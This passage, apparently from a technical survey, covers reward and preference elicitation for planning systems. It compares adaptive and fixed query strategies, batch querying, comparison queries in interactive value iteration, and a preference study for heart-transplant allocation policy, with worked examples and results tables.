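In the running example, r(A) lies in [0, 8]. An adaptive system can place it in one of four cells of width 2 with two questions, first about 4 and then about either 2 or 6. The fixed list needs three, at 2, 4 and 6. If a user's reward for A is 5, the answers are yes, yes and no. The yes at 4 already implies the yes at 2, so the question about 2 is wasted. If the reward is 3, the question about 6 is wasted instead. Which question is wasted depends on the user, so the system cannot drop either one in advance.

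The gap grows quickly. With k = 5 there are 32 cells, and the system needs five adaptive questions or 31 fixed ones. For 12 parameters, that is 60 adaptive questions or 372 fixed ones. The online arm on COACH also needed about 60. At ten seconds per answer, the adaptive questions take ten minutes and the fixed ones just over an hour. If the user will only answer 60 questions, or five per parameter, adaptive halving narrows each interval to 1/32 of its width, while five evenly spaced fixed questions narrow it to 1/6.

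The fixed list is long because bound queries about the same reward overlap so much. As the bound rises, the answers can change from yes to no only once, so 31 questions have only 32 possible patterns of answers. With other kinds of yes-or-no questions, a fixed list could be as short as the adaptive sequence. For r(A), the system could ask "is it at least 4?" and "is it either between 2 and 4 or at least 6?" The two answers identify which of the four cells contains r(A). But the second question is awkward to answer, and no single standard gamble can express it.

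### Finding a good policy can take far fewer questions

This arithmetic applies to locating every reward, but the system only needs a policy with low regret. The table shows how much two questions about r(A) can reduce minimax regret in the running example, where it starts at 22.5. The last column gives the highest minimax regret that could remain across all possible answers.

| Placement of the two questions | Numbers asked about | Highest remaining regret |
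|---|---|---|
| Fixed, evenly spaced | 2.67 and 5.33 | 10.5 |
| Adaptive, at midpoints | 4, then 2 or 6 | 6.75 |
| Fixed, placed to reduce regret | 3.73 and 4.27 | 5.73 |
| Adaptive, placed to reduce regret | 4, then 3.65 or 4.35 | 5.18 |

The well-placed fixed list has lower worst-case regret than adaptive halving. Both of its numbers are near the middle of B's interval, [3, 5], where it is hardest to tell whether A or B is better. Placing the questions well and also adapting them lowers the worst case by only another 10%. However, halving leaves no regret for users whose reward for A is below 2 or at least 6, while the list in the third row leaves some for everyone.

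When the regret target is strict, a fixed list again needs many more questions than an adaptive system. If r(A) and r(B) are almost equal, the system needs boundaries close to both of them to prove that regret is low. The two values could lie anywhere between 3 and 5, so a fixed list needs closely spaced boundaries across that whole range. Halving the target roughly doubles the length of the list but adds only one or two questions for an adaptive system.

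### Theorems from other models

An adaptive system can always ignore the answers and ask a fixed list of questions, so the best adaptive strategy is never worse than the best fixed list. Kratsios, Neuman and Petersen (2026), in *Adaptivity Under Realizability Constraints*, prove this for learners that reconstruct an unknown function from its values at chosen points. The result compares only the best strategies of each kind, so a particular adaptive rule, such as midpoint halving in the table, can still do worse than a good list.

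The gap between adaptive queries and a fixed list is exponential for a family of functions that each encode a hidden path through nested cubes. A cube in d dimensions splits into 2ᵈ smaller cubes, one of which lies on the path, and that cube splits in the same way, for L levels in total. An adaptive learner queries the centres of the 2ᵈ smaller cubes at each level, finds the one on the path and continues inside it, reconstructing the function exactly with 2ᵈ · L queries. Any fixed list with fewer than 2 to the power d(L − 1) points misses at least one entire cube at the second-to-last level. If the path goes through that cube, the learner cannot tell where the path ends. In two dimensions with six levels, 24 adaptive queries are enough, while a fixed list needs at least 1,024.

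The reason, as with bound queries, is that each answer gives information about only a small region, and only the earlier answers show which region matters. The theorem assumes exact function values and measures the worst error over the whole family, so it does not predict the gap for a typical user.

The gap is smaller, though still large, in a model where people choose at random. In *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time*, Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2026) assume that each of n items has a hidden weight, and that a user shown a set of items picks each one with probability proportional to its weight. To predict these probabilities for every possible set within any constant error, adaptive questioning needs on the order of n log n choices. A fixed list needs at least n² log n, and n² log² n are enough.

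The proof of the lower bound uses items that form hidden pairs. The two items in a pair have similar weights, but the pairs differ so much that an item from a heavier pair practically always beats one from a lighter pair. The system can learn the odds within a pair only by comparing its two items. An adaptive system can sort the items first and then compare neighbours. When the questions are written in advance, the pairs are unknown and a question about two given items has only a 1 in n − 1 chance of comparing a hidden pair, so roughly n times as many questions are necessary. For the upper bound, the system asks about every possible pair of items a fixed number of times and then runs an adaptive algorithm on the recorded answers.

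This result assumes that the weights can differ by any amount. Chierichetti and colleagues note that a known limit would make the problem much simpler, because the system could compare every item with the same reference item. The system can list these comparisons in advance, with enough repetitions to average out the randomness. Bound queries already work similarly, since each standard gamble compares an outcome with the same best and worst outcomes, and the initial intervals limit how far apart the rewards can be. The factor of n therefore probably doesn't carry over to reward elicitation with bound queries, although the gap between k and 2ᵏ − 1 remains.

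Kratsios and colleagues also describe functions for which a fixed list of queries works as well as adaptive queries. The values at a few known points determine all the function's other values, so a learner with unlimited computing power can calculate the rest without further queries. That calculation can be too hard for a neural network of limited size. Adaptive queries then help, because the network can query the value it needs instead of calculating it.

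In another of their examples, computing limits have the opposite effect. The early answers determine where the one informative query is, but a network of limited size can't calculate its location, so adaptive queries have no advantage over a fixed list. A reward elicitation system may face a similar problem if the best next question takes minutes to find and the user will only wait a second.

### What simulations have found

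Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, tested the effect of revising the order of questions between answers. Their system looks for the best of a set of alternatives by asking how strongly the user prefers one to another. With 15 alternatives, there are 105 pairs. After a small initial set of comparisons, the system ranks the alternatives and asks the user to compare the leader with the second, then with the third, and so on. One version updates the ranking after every answer, and the other keeps the initial order.

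Updating helped most when there were many alternatives and few questions. This makes sense, because the first ranking is based on few comparisons. If that ranking puts a mediocre alternative on top, the frozen version uses its next questions to compare all the others with it. With enough questions, both versions ask about most pairs anyway.

The largest recent reduction in the number of comparisons comes from a simulation of assistive robots. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, consider devices such as exoskeletons, where a user tries a new control setting and says whether it is better than the previous one. They simulated 30 users whose preferences depended on eight outcomes, such as effort or fatigue. The table shows how many comparisons each method needed to predict the users' preferences between new pairs of outcomes with 10%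 error.

| Method | Comparisons needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 958 | 32 hours |
| Mutual information | 563 | 19 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 14 hours |

The mutual information method picks the setting whose comparison should reveal the most about the user's reward function. Boundary lookahead picks the trial that should most reduce uncertainty about a whole group of settings that the user might find about as good as the current one. It also takes into account what the trial would reveal about the device's effects on the user.

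The random settings don't depend on the answers, so someone could have written them down in advance. A carefully designed list might have needed far fewer than the 958 comparisons that random settings needed. The difference between 958 and 413 therefore combines the benefit of adapting the questions with the benefit of designing them at all. Adapting the questions also doesn't always help. With the largest number of outcomes tested, mutual information needed more comparisons than random settings. Park and Collins suggest that it favored regions where the models disagreed only because they had little data there.

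Much of the effort also went into distinguishing between options that the user valued almost equally. Without those pairs in the test, boundary lookahead needed only about 50 comparisons. After 1,000 comparisons, it chose about as good a control setting as mutual information did when all settings were available, and a better one when new restrictions ruled some out. Boundary lookahead has not yet been tested with people.

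### When the order hardly matters

In some settings, adapting the questions has almost no effect. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI assistant that asks a new user up to five questions about how to present an answer, such as how formal or detailed it should be. The paper's method, CAPE, first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. The paper compares CAPE with two language models trained to ask questions. One, which it calls GRPO after the training algorithm, was trained by reinforcement learning on the quality of the final answer. The other, CollabLLM, was trained for general conversation.

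In the table, a score of 0% means the final answer fitted the simulated user no better than one written without knowledge of their preferences, and 100% means it fitted as well as one written with their complete profile. The ranges cover four sets of tasks.

| Method | How often different answers led to different next questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM | 28–44% | 20–26% |
| GRPO | 0–28% | 55–76% |
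| Average preferences, no questions | – | 72–82% |
| CAPE | 39–62% | 77–87% |

GRPO tended to settle on a fixed sequence of questions. It asked every user the same questions on the mathematics tasks, where it scored highest. CollabLLM adapted more often than GRPO on every set of tasks but scored far lower, because its questions were mostly too general. Adapting the next question to earlier answers helps little unless the system can identify which question would be informative.

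CAPE's advantage depends little on the order of its questions. When it picked questions at random, it needed six to do as well as with five adaptive ones. After five questions, random selection was 0.01 points behind the best adaptive rule on a five-point scale, which is within the variation between trials. But without the learned connections between preferences, scores stayed close to those for average preferences, even after more questions.

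These connections explain why the order matters so little. If people who want formal definitions also tend to want a structured format, an answer about either preference helps predict both, so almost any question improves the whole prediction. A reward set made of separate intervals has no such connections, so an answer about r(A) leaves the interval for r(B) unchanged. To get a similar benefit, a reward elicitation system would need data from earlier users, and its regret guarantee would then have to allow for new users who don't fit the pattern.

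### Asking in batches

A system can also ask questions in batches and revise its plans after each batch. This takes few rounds for bound queries. The 12 parameters in the earlier calculation are independent, so the system can ask one question about each and halve all 12 intervals in a single round. Five such rounds narrow every interval to 1/32 of its width with the same 60 questions. To use fewer rounds, the system has to ask several questions about each parameter per round. For example, three questions divide an interval into four.

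| Rounds | Questions per parameter | Questions for 12 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 372 |
| 2 | 10 | 120 |
| 3 | 7 | 84 |
| 4 | 6 | 72 |
| 5 | 5 | 60 |

Adding a second round eliminates two thirds of the questions. In the first round, three questions divide each interval into four parts, and in the second, seven more divide the correct part into eight. Revising the list once therefore gives most of the benefit of revising it after every answer.

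Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, use batches to learn reward functions from comparisons of a robot's movements. Each round has three steps:

1. The system finds 16 varied reward functions that are consistent with the answers so far.
2. It generates movements and looks for pairs on which these reward functions disagree. It only asks about a pair if at least five of the 16 favour each side. It continues until it has ten pairs.
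3. The user says which movement in each pair is better, and the system removes all the reward functions that conflict with the answers.

The system only asks about pairs that the possible reward functions rank differently, so either answer to a comparison should rule out some of those functions. The answers from one batch together determine which functions remain.

Xie and colleagues prove a bound on the total number of comparisons, assuming that every answer is correct. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned reward function disagrees with the user on at most a share ε of comparisons after a number of questions on the order of

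ζ · (d · log ζ + log(log(1/ε) / δ)) · log(1/ε).

Here d measures how flexible the reward model is. The disagreement coefficient ζ is large if reward functions that are already nearly right still disagree on many comparisons. The last factor, log(1/ε), is the most important. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% doubles it, which roughly doubles the bound. The standard bounds for randomly chosen comparisons grow in proportion to 1/ε, so the same reduction takes about ten times as many questions. The formula is little help in predicting how long a particular session will take, because it leaves out constant factors and d can be huge for a neural network.

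On a simulated walking task, Xie and colleagues got similar results with batch sizes of 5, 10, 15 and 20, even though a fifth of the answers were wrong. They did not test batches of one, but the results give no sign that revising the questions more often would have helped much.

A batch also gives the system a simple way to tolerate mistakes. It can keep every reward function that matches at least eight of the ten answers, rather than requiring all ten to match. The user's actual reward function then stays in the set as long as no more than two answers in the batch are wrong. But each batch removes less of the set, so the session may take longer. With 30% of the answers wrong, this method scored 417 on the walking task, compared with 473 for planning with the true rewards and 277 for a standard method. The researchers had set the tolerance to the actual error rate, which a real system would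 have to guess.

### When a fixed list is the better choice

A single list makes most sense when each round of contact is slow or expensive. In the calculation for 12 parameters, one round needs 252 more questions than two rounds. At ten seconds each, the extra questions take 42 minutes, so the single list finishes sooner only if a second round would cause a longer delay than that. A second round by post would take far longer, but few people would fill in a form with 372 questions. A list of 120 is more realistic, but it divides each interval into only 11 parts, while 120 questions spread over two rounds could divide it into 32.

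Fixed lists also suit surveys that many people answer at the same time. Researchers only have to design the list once and can send it to everyone, whereas an adaptive system has to choose questions separately for each person. If the list turns out to be poor, they can improve it for the next group.

When everyone answers the same questions, people are easier to compare and the statistical analysis is simpler. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek point out that when earlier answers determine which comparisons follow, the sampling distribution of the estimates changes, so the usual error formulas no longer apply. A Bayesian analysis avoids this problem because it depends only on the questions the user answered, but it requires assumptions about the user's likely preferences.

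Adaptive halving is possible without a computer during the interview, because a paper form can include instructions such as "if yes, go to question 24". For one parameter, the form needs a question for each of the 31 boundaries, and a user answers only five of them. For 12 parameters, the form has 372 questions, and a user answers 60. A paper form doesn't work for the current-solution rule, because the next question can depend on the answers about every parameter. A form that covered every possible sequence of 60 answers would have more than 10¹⁸ branches.

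A fixed list may also be safer if the system's model of its users is wrong. Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, make this point about systems that predict people's answers from a set of typical profiles. If an early answer suggests the wrong profile, an adaptive system may choose all its later questions to suit that profile, whereas a fixed list covers the same topics for everyone. They expect a fixed list to generally need more questions, because it can't adapt to individual answers.

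A static strategy can build its list by adding one question at a time, each time choosing the question expected to leave the least uncertainty once the user has answered the whole list. This requires averaging over all possible patterns of answers, which can take more computing than choosing questions during a session, when the system already knows the earlier answers. Five bound queries about each of 12 rewards allow 6¹² patterns, about two billion, and finding the list with the lowest worst-case regret could mean computing minimax regret for each.

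## Asking for comparisons, before or during planning

Even well-chosen questions are useful only if the user can answer them. Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015) write in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* that bound queries "can be cognitively difficult to answer". Regan and Boutilier had already addressed this objection with the standard gamble, which avoids reward units. But the user still has to judge the immediate reward of one action in one state, separately from its later consequences.

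A *comparison query* asks which of two results the user prefers. In the running example, the system could ask whether the user would rather end up in A's state or B's. If the user's rewards are 5 for A and 4 for B, the user picks A. This one answer reduces minimax regret from 22.5 to zero, because A is the best choice whenever r(A) is at least r(B). Proving that A is best took three bound queries.

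In larger problems, what the user should compare is less obvious. Regan and Boutilier considered whole policies, which let the user judge long-term value directly but are hard to understand. Trajectories (sequences of states and actions) are easier to picture but contain irrelevant detail, so Regan and Boutilier suggested summarising a trajectory by counting the events that bring rewards. Weng and Zanuttini's interactive value iteration uses such counts both for planning and in its questions to the user.

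### Planning with counts of unknown rewards

Ordinary value iteration solves an MDP whose rewards are known. It starts with a value of zero in every state and repeats the update

new v(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · old v(s′)].

After t rounds, v(s) is the most that a policy can earn in t steps from s. Finding the maximum requires numerical rewards, but Weng and Zanuttini assume only that the rewards come in k levels, r1 < r2 < … < rk, whose order is known. Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, in *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor*, give the example of a doctor who can say that a patient is "in a critical condition" or "doing well" but would be unlikely to give either state a number. The lowest level can be set to 0 and the highest to 1, which only fixes the scale.

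The algorithm replaces each value with a list of k counts, the discounted expected number of times the plan collects each reward level. The update works as before, one count at a time, until the algorithm has to decide which of two actions is better. Let their count lists be v and v′. The algorithm tries three things in order:

1. For each level, it compares how many rewards of that level or higher the two actions collect. If v has at least as many at every level, v is at least as good whatever the rewards are.
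2. It solves a linear program that minimises (v − v′) · r over all reward functions consistent with the answers so far. If the minimum is not negative, v is at least as good. It also runs the test with v and v′ swapped.
3. If neither test settles the matter, it asks the user.

Suppose there are four levels. One action collects r1 and r3 once each, and another collects r2 twice. The first action collects more rewards of level 3 or higher, but the second collects more of level 2 or higher, so the order alone does not decide between them. The algorithm asks, "r1 + r3 or 2 × r2?" If the user prefers the first, it adds the constraint

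r1 + r3 − 2 · r2 ≥ 0,

which means r3 ≥ 2 · r2, since r1 is 0. This removes exactly half of the possible combinations of r2 and r3. It also settles other comparisons. The algorithm no longer has to ask "r1 + r4 or 2 × r2?", because r4 is higher than r3.

Every step brings exactly one reward, so both sides of a question contain the same number of rewards. Dividing the count of each reward by that total turns the question into a choice between two lotteries, such as a coin toss between r1 and r3 or a guaranteed r2. The standard gamble is therefore a special case of these comparisons, and the lottery version relies on the same assumption about expected utility. Presenting the rewards as bundles instead requires assuming that two rewards of the same level are worth exactly twice as much as one.

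Most real questions would involve fractional counts, because of discounting and random transitions. A user might have to compare 3.2 of one reward plus 1.7 of another with 4.9 of a third.

Weng and Zanuttini proved that the number of questions is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem. For example, with 90 states and ten actions, each round needs at most 90 × 9 = 810 comparisons. With a discount factor of 0.95, changes shrink to a thousandth of their original size in about 135 rounds, which gives a rough upper limit of 109,000 questions. On a server-allocation problem of this size, the algorithm needed 188.65 questions on average, because the order of the rewards and the earlier answers settled nearly all the comparisons.

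### How Gilbert and colleagues reduced the number of questions

Gilbert and colleagues made three changes to the algorithm. The table shows the average number of questions over 20 runs as they added each change to the previous ones.

| Version | Server allocation | COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| Delayed questions | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Most informative question first | 86.9 | 77.85 |
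| Small early errors allowed | 66.3 | 71.2 |

The original algorithm goes through the actions one at a time and keeps the best so far, asking the user whenever it cannot tell whether the next one is better. It may ask the user to compare the first two actions and then find that a third beats both. The delayed version never asks for that unnecessary comparison, because it first computes the counts for all the actions and discards any that another action beats.

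When the algorithm holds its questions until the end of a round, it can also choose their order. It collects the open comparisons from every state and starts with the one whose answer should settle the most. Gilbert and colleagues tested three ways to estimate this. One counts how many other open comparisons the less helpful answer would settle. Another uses the linear programs to estimate how much of the reward set lies on each side of the question. The third draws 5,000 random reward functions from the set and finds the question that splits them most evenly. All three worked about equally well, with the random sample slightly ahead.

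The last change lets the algorithm discard an action in round t if that action could be better than another by at most e^(−t). With rewards between 0 and 1, this tolerance is 0.37 in the first round and less than 0.001 by the seventh. Early rounds compare plans that last only a few steps, and many of these comparisons don't affect the best long-term policy. If the algorithm discards the wrong action, the discount factor shrinks the effect of the error in every later round. Value iteration also converges to the correct values from any starting point, so the main drawback is extra rounds of computing. The algorithm runs until the tolerance is below one ten-millionth.

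On random MDPs with 300 states and ten reward levels, the three changes reduced the number of questions from about 120 to about 40. The improved algorithm needed only slightly more questions as the number of states grew. The number of questions depended much more on the number of reward levels, as did the number of nondominated policies.

### Why these counts can't be compared with bound-query counts

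On COACH, the improved algorithm needed 71.2 comparisons, while Regan and Boutilier's online arm needed about 60 bound queries. On server allocation, the improved algorithm needed 66.3 comparisons, while it took 200 bound queries to bring regret almost to zero. These figures don't show that comparisons are better than bound queries for servers and worse for dementia care.

Interactive value iteration starts with the order of all the rewards, which can save many questions. Twelve rewards have about 479 million possible orders, so finding the right one would take at least 29 yes-or-no questions in the worst case. In the running example, a system that started with the order r(A) > r(B) > r(C) would pick A without asking anything. But the bound-query experiments started with an interval for each reward, which interactive value iteration does not have.

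The two methods also stop for different reasons. Interactive value iteration stops when the counts change by less than 0.001 from one round to the next. In the 2011 experiment, regret in the online arm reached zero only when its policy was proven optimal. Gilbert and colleagues report no regret figures, so it is unclear how many comparisons their method would have needed to reach a given regret target.

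The test problems also differed. Both versions of COACH had 14 steps and seven actions, but Gilbert and colleagues drew the transition probabilities at random, subject to constraints such as stronger prompts being more likely to work. A comparison of several rewards with fractional counts may also take people longer to answer than a standard gamble about one outcome, whereas simulated users answer both instantly.

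### Finding the candidate policies first

Gilbert and colleagues also tried having the algorithm wait three rounds before asking anything, and it then needed only about 25 questions on random MDPs with 50 states, five actions and ten reward levels. But the algorithm has to keep every count list that might still be best, and the number of lists can grow very quickly.

A system that asks questions only after planning must first find all the nondominated policies. In 2016, Alizadeh and colleagues approximated this set and reused it for many users. Their system asks each user to compare pairs of policies, represented by their counts. It picks the pair that splits 1,000 random reward functions most evenly, and it does not need to know the order of the rewards. The table compares this system with interactive value iteration on MDPs with 128 states and five actions.

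| Reward dimensions | Policies prepared | Questions with prepared policies | Questions with interactive value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.79 | 2.52 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 154.4 | 15.99 | 42.15 |
| 4 | 32.2 | 15.7 | 67.79 |

Using prepared policies reduced the number of questions, and the average loss was only about 5% higher. Interactive value iteration uses questions to compare plans for the next few steps, which no user would ever be offered, while the prepared set contains only complete policies.

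However, Alizadeh and colleagues compared their system with the original algorithm, not the improved 2015 version. On servers and COACH, the improvements cut the number of questions by 58% to 65%. A similar reduction in their comparison would have left 15 to 18 questions with three reward dimensions, about as many as with prepared policies. With four dimensions, it would have left 24 to 28, so prepared policies would still have needed fewer questions.

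Asking later also takes more computation during the session. With three dimensions, the search took 229 seconds per user, or about 14 seconds per question, not counting the time to prepare the policies. Interactive value iteration took seven seconds for the whole session.

### The best single question is about policies

*Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2017) studies which question a robot should ask when a user will answer only one. The question has k possible answers, and the robot has a list of possible reward functions with a probability for each. The aim is to choose the question that maximizes the expected value of the robot's best policy after it hears the answer.

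They show that the robot only has to consider questions of the form "which of these k policies do you prefer?" They adapt the argument from earlier work on general decision problems. For any other question with k answers, each answer would lead the robot to choose some policy. The robot could instead show the user those k policies and ask which is best. Whatever the user's rewards are, the policy they pick is at least as good as the one the robot would have chosen after the original question.

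Suppose the running example has only two possible reward functions, each with probability one half. One has r(A) = 8 and r(B) = 3, and the other has r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 5. If the robot asks nothing, it gets 36 on average whether it chooses A or B. If it asks the user to choose between them, it gets 72 in the first case and 45 in the second, an average of 58.5.

A realistic problem has too many policies to try every set of k, so Zhang and colleagues build the set one policy at a time. They start with the policy that has the highest expected value and repeatedly add the one that most increases the expected value of the user's favourite in the set. The NRV algorithm works similarly but targets the worst-case error instead of the average gain. A mixed-integer program finds each addition without listing the policies. The resulting set achieves at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ of the best possible expected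 value, which is 75% for two options and never less than 63%.

The user may be unable to judge a whole policy, since it specifies an action for every state. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a question about short trajectories whose answer best predicts the answer to the policy question. They call this step *projection*:

1. For each policy in the question, the robot picks a possible reward function under which that policy beats the others in the set.
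2. From a given starting state, it generates a short trajectory that would be optimal under each of those reward functions.
3. It repeats this for other starting states and uses the one where the user's choice of trajectory should leave the least uncertainty about which policy they would have chosen.

The robot assumes that the user picks the trajectory most similar to what they would do, rather than the one with the highest reward along the way, because a short trajectory might be heading for a large reward without reaching it.

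Zhang and colleagues tested projection on a simulated robot that collects rocks, with five or ten possible reward functions. With two options per question, projection did better than methods designed to reduce overall uncertainty about the rewards or to show trajectories that differ as much as possible. The gap was largest when a few distinctions mattered much more than the rest. In a driving test, for instance, knowing whether the user wants to avoid hitting other cars matters more than knowing which lane they prefer, but the method that maximised the difference between trajectories compared the far left of the road with the far right.

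The advantage shrank as the number of options grew. With a longer series of yes-or-no questions, ruling out half the remaining reward functions each time becomes a good strategy. Choosing questions for their effect on the policy therefore seems most valuable when the user will answer only a few.

### Comparing outcomes of heart transplant policy

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, dated October 2026, asks people to compare the long-term results of a policy without describing the policy itself. An allocation policy decides which patient gets each scarce donor heart. US officials are considering a points system for hearts like the one already used for lungs. To set the points, they ask people to compare patient attributes, such as blood type and distance from the donor. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University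 and the Medical University of South Carolina, argue that officials should ask people what they want the allocation to achieve, not how to allocate the organs. Someone who wants transplants to add as many years of life as possible may not know how many points distance should get to achieve that.

Their questions instead describe six results of a policy:

- the average number of life years gained per donor heart
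- the one-year survival rate of patients on the waiting list who do not get a transplant
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are hard to match for biological reasons
- the average distance a heart travels.

In one question, the second option added 0.7 life years per donor and raised waiting-list survival from 53.5% to 67.4%. But it lowered the share of patients transplanted within a year from 77.1% to 75.2%, and the rate for disadvantaged communities from 62.6% to 57.2%. Participants could choose either option or say it was too close to call.

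The system assumes that each person values a policy by a weighted sum of the six results, each scaled so that higher is better. Some assumption like this is necessary because the researchers prove that if preferences only have to rise with each result, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome for just two people can grow exponentially with the number of results.

#### Cutting planes, then sieving

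The system starts with *cutting planes*. It keeps the set of all weightings consistent with the answers so far and finds a point near the set's centre. It then constructs two outcomes for the user to compare. They would be equally good under the central weighting and differ in the direction where the remaining weightings seem most spread out. Either answer removes a large part of the set. This works quickly at first but can stall before the weights are precise, and there is no limit on how many questions it might need. The system therefore switches to another method after 30 questions, unless the remaining set is already small enough.

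The second method, *sieving*, searches a grid of millions of possible outcomes for the user's favourite. The outcomes and the weights are both lists of six numbers, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. On that scale, the outcome with the highest weighted sum is the one whose numbers equal the weights, so finding the favourite outcome also reveals the weights. The system repeats two steps:

1. It draws a random sample of the remaining outcomes and has the user sort them by comparing pairs.
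2. From the sorted order and the earlier answers, it works out which other outcomes cannot beat the winner, and discards them.

On average, each round removes at least half of the remaining outcomes. Once few are left, the user compares them directly. For d results and a maximum error of ε in the weights, the expected number of questions is at most on the order of

d² · log²(1/ε) · log(d · log(1/ε)),

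plus the 30 from the first phase.

Any method that guarantees this accuracy needs at least on the order of d · log(1/ε) questions in the worst case, because the number of weightings the system must tell apart grows like (1/ε)^(d − 1) and each answer has only three possible values. With six results and an error of 0.05, there are about 20⁵, or 3.2 million, weightings if we ignore constant factors, so the system needs at least 14 answers to tell them apart. Halving the error adds only about three questions to this minimum.

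In simulations with random weights, the combined method needed fewer questions than either phase alone or a version of minimax regret adapted to learn the weights. It needed about as many questions as a recent method based on binary search, but was more accurate when some answers were wrong.

#### What the participants wanted

Twenty-six members of academic communities completed the study. They answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. This average covers only people who were willing to finish, because the researchers excluded those who gave up, after 8.3 questions on average.

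Each participant then answered ten more random questions as a test. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% excluding those too close to call. Most errors involved options of similar value. For the 13 participants who gave written explanations, the weights predicted 82.3% of the answers. Three language models also read those explanations, and the best language-model method predicted 79.2%.

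On average, participants gave life years a weight of 0.37, waiting-list survival 0.28, and distance 0.04. But they disagreed considerably (the standard deviation of the survival weight was 0.20), so the average weights may describe few of them well.

The researchers used the average weights to train a new allocation policy on data from January to March 2019, then simulated April to December. The table compares the new policy with current US policy, with a simple policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years, and with the best allocation possible with knowledge of every future patient and donor.

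| | Current US policy | Life years only | New policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Miles per donor heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Competitive ratio | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The *competitive ratio* is a policy's weighted score divided by the score with perfect foresight. The new policy had a ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.66 for current policy, and did better on every result except distance.

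The life-years policy, which needs no weights, already scored 0.92, so most of this gain did not depend on the 40 questions. The elicited weights helped mainly with fairness, raising the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities by more than five percentage points over the life-years policy. They were also needed to measure how well any of the policies matched what participants wanted. A different group, such as patients on the waiting list, might have chosen different weights and so changed all the ratios.

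### Low regret doesn't mean the weights are known

Regan and Boutilier stop asking questions once regret is low, whereas the study's researchers measure success by how accurately they learn the weights. They argue that low regret on one set of policies is not enough for their purpose, because the set of achievable results changes with the patients, the supply of donors and medical practice.

A case with two results, life years and fairness, illustrates the argument. Suppose policy X scores 0.8 on life years and 0.6 on fairness, and policy Y scores 0.7 and 0.5. X is better on both, so its regret is zero before the system has asked a single question, and the weights could still be anything. Now a new policy Z becomes available, with 0.5 on life years and 0.9 on fairness. If w is the weight on life years and 1 − w the weight on fairness, X is better than Z by

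0.3 · w − 0.3 · (1 − w) = 0.3 · (2w − 1).

X is better only if w is above one half, and otherwise it could lose up to 0.3. The earlier proof of zero regret still holds for X and Y but does not cover Z.

Minimax regret can still be used to learn the weights if the set of options is rich enough. Suppose it contains every outcome on the study's scale. If the true weights are u and the system picks the outcome that is best under its estimate û, the regret is

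1 − û · u = ½ · ‖û − u‖²,

or half the squared distance between the estimated and true weights. To get within 0.05 of the weights, the system has to bring this regret down to 0.00125.

Approximate weights also leave some regret on any particular set of policies. If the error is at most 0.05 and the outcomes are on the same scale, the policy that looks best can be worse than the actual best by up to √2 × 0.05, or about 0.07. This limit holds for any future set of policies, so the 40 questions are worthwhile when the answers will be reused. But for a choice between two known policies, such as A and B, one direct comparison finds the better one.

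## Deciding when to stop, and what wrong answers do to the guarantee

Regan and Boutilier's system stops asking questions when the certified regret (the computed regret plus any value error) falls to a tolerance chosen in advance. *RIGA* (2023), which combines regret-based questions with a genetic search algorithm, applies the same stopping rule to minimax regret. With a tolerance of zero, RIGA ends with the user's preferred solution.

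The tolerance may be easier to choose as a loss per step. In the running example, each reward counts nine times, so a regret of 4.5 equals a loss of half a reward unit at every step.

### Setting the tolerance against the cost of a question

A higher tolerance saves questions but allows a larger loss. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) combines both considerations in one score. The robot scores each possible question by subtracting a penalty from the information it expects to gain, then asks the question with the highest score. The paper proves that the robot should stop exactly when the highest score is negative. The penalty can reflect how long an answer takes or how many similar questions the user has already seen.

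*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tests this rule with simulated users in four environments. In all four, the total information gained minus the total cost was close to the best achievable. The researchers had first tuned the cost on 100 simulated users so that questions stopped being worthwhile at about the point where learning levelled off. With real users, someone has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of a person's time.

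The same comparison works for regret if the cost of a question is expressed in reward units. Suppose each question costs 2 and the user has just said that A is at least 4, which leaves a regret of 7.5. The best next question, "is r(A) at least 5?", would leave a regret of zero after a yes and 6 after a no. The question is guaranteed to reduce regret by only 1.5, which is less than its cost, so a system that considers only the worst case stops asking. If every value of r(A) between 4 and 8 is equally likely, a yes has probability 3/4 and the expected reduction is 6, which is more than the cost, so a system that averages over the answers asks the question.

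Looking only one question ahead is also riskier with regret than with information gain, which Bıyık and colleagues note has diminishing returns. In the running example, the second midpoint question reduced regret by 0.75 and the third by 6.75.

The user answers the questions once, but the regret recurs every time someone runs the policy. A caregiver whose answers will guide a system several times a day for a year therefore has good reason to accept a longer session than someone making a single decision.

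### A good policy usually comes before the proof

On the random MDPs of 2009, Regan and Boutilier found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, while proving a policy optimal took just under 100 on average. Roughly half the questions therefore went into the proof and gave the user little except certainty.

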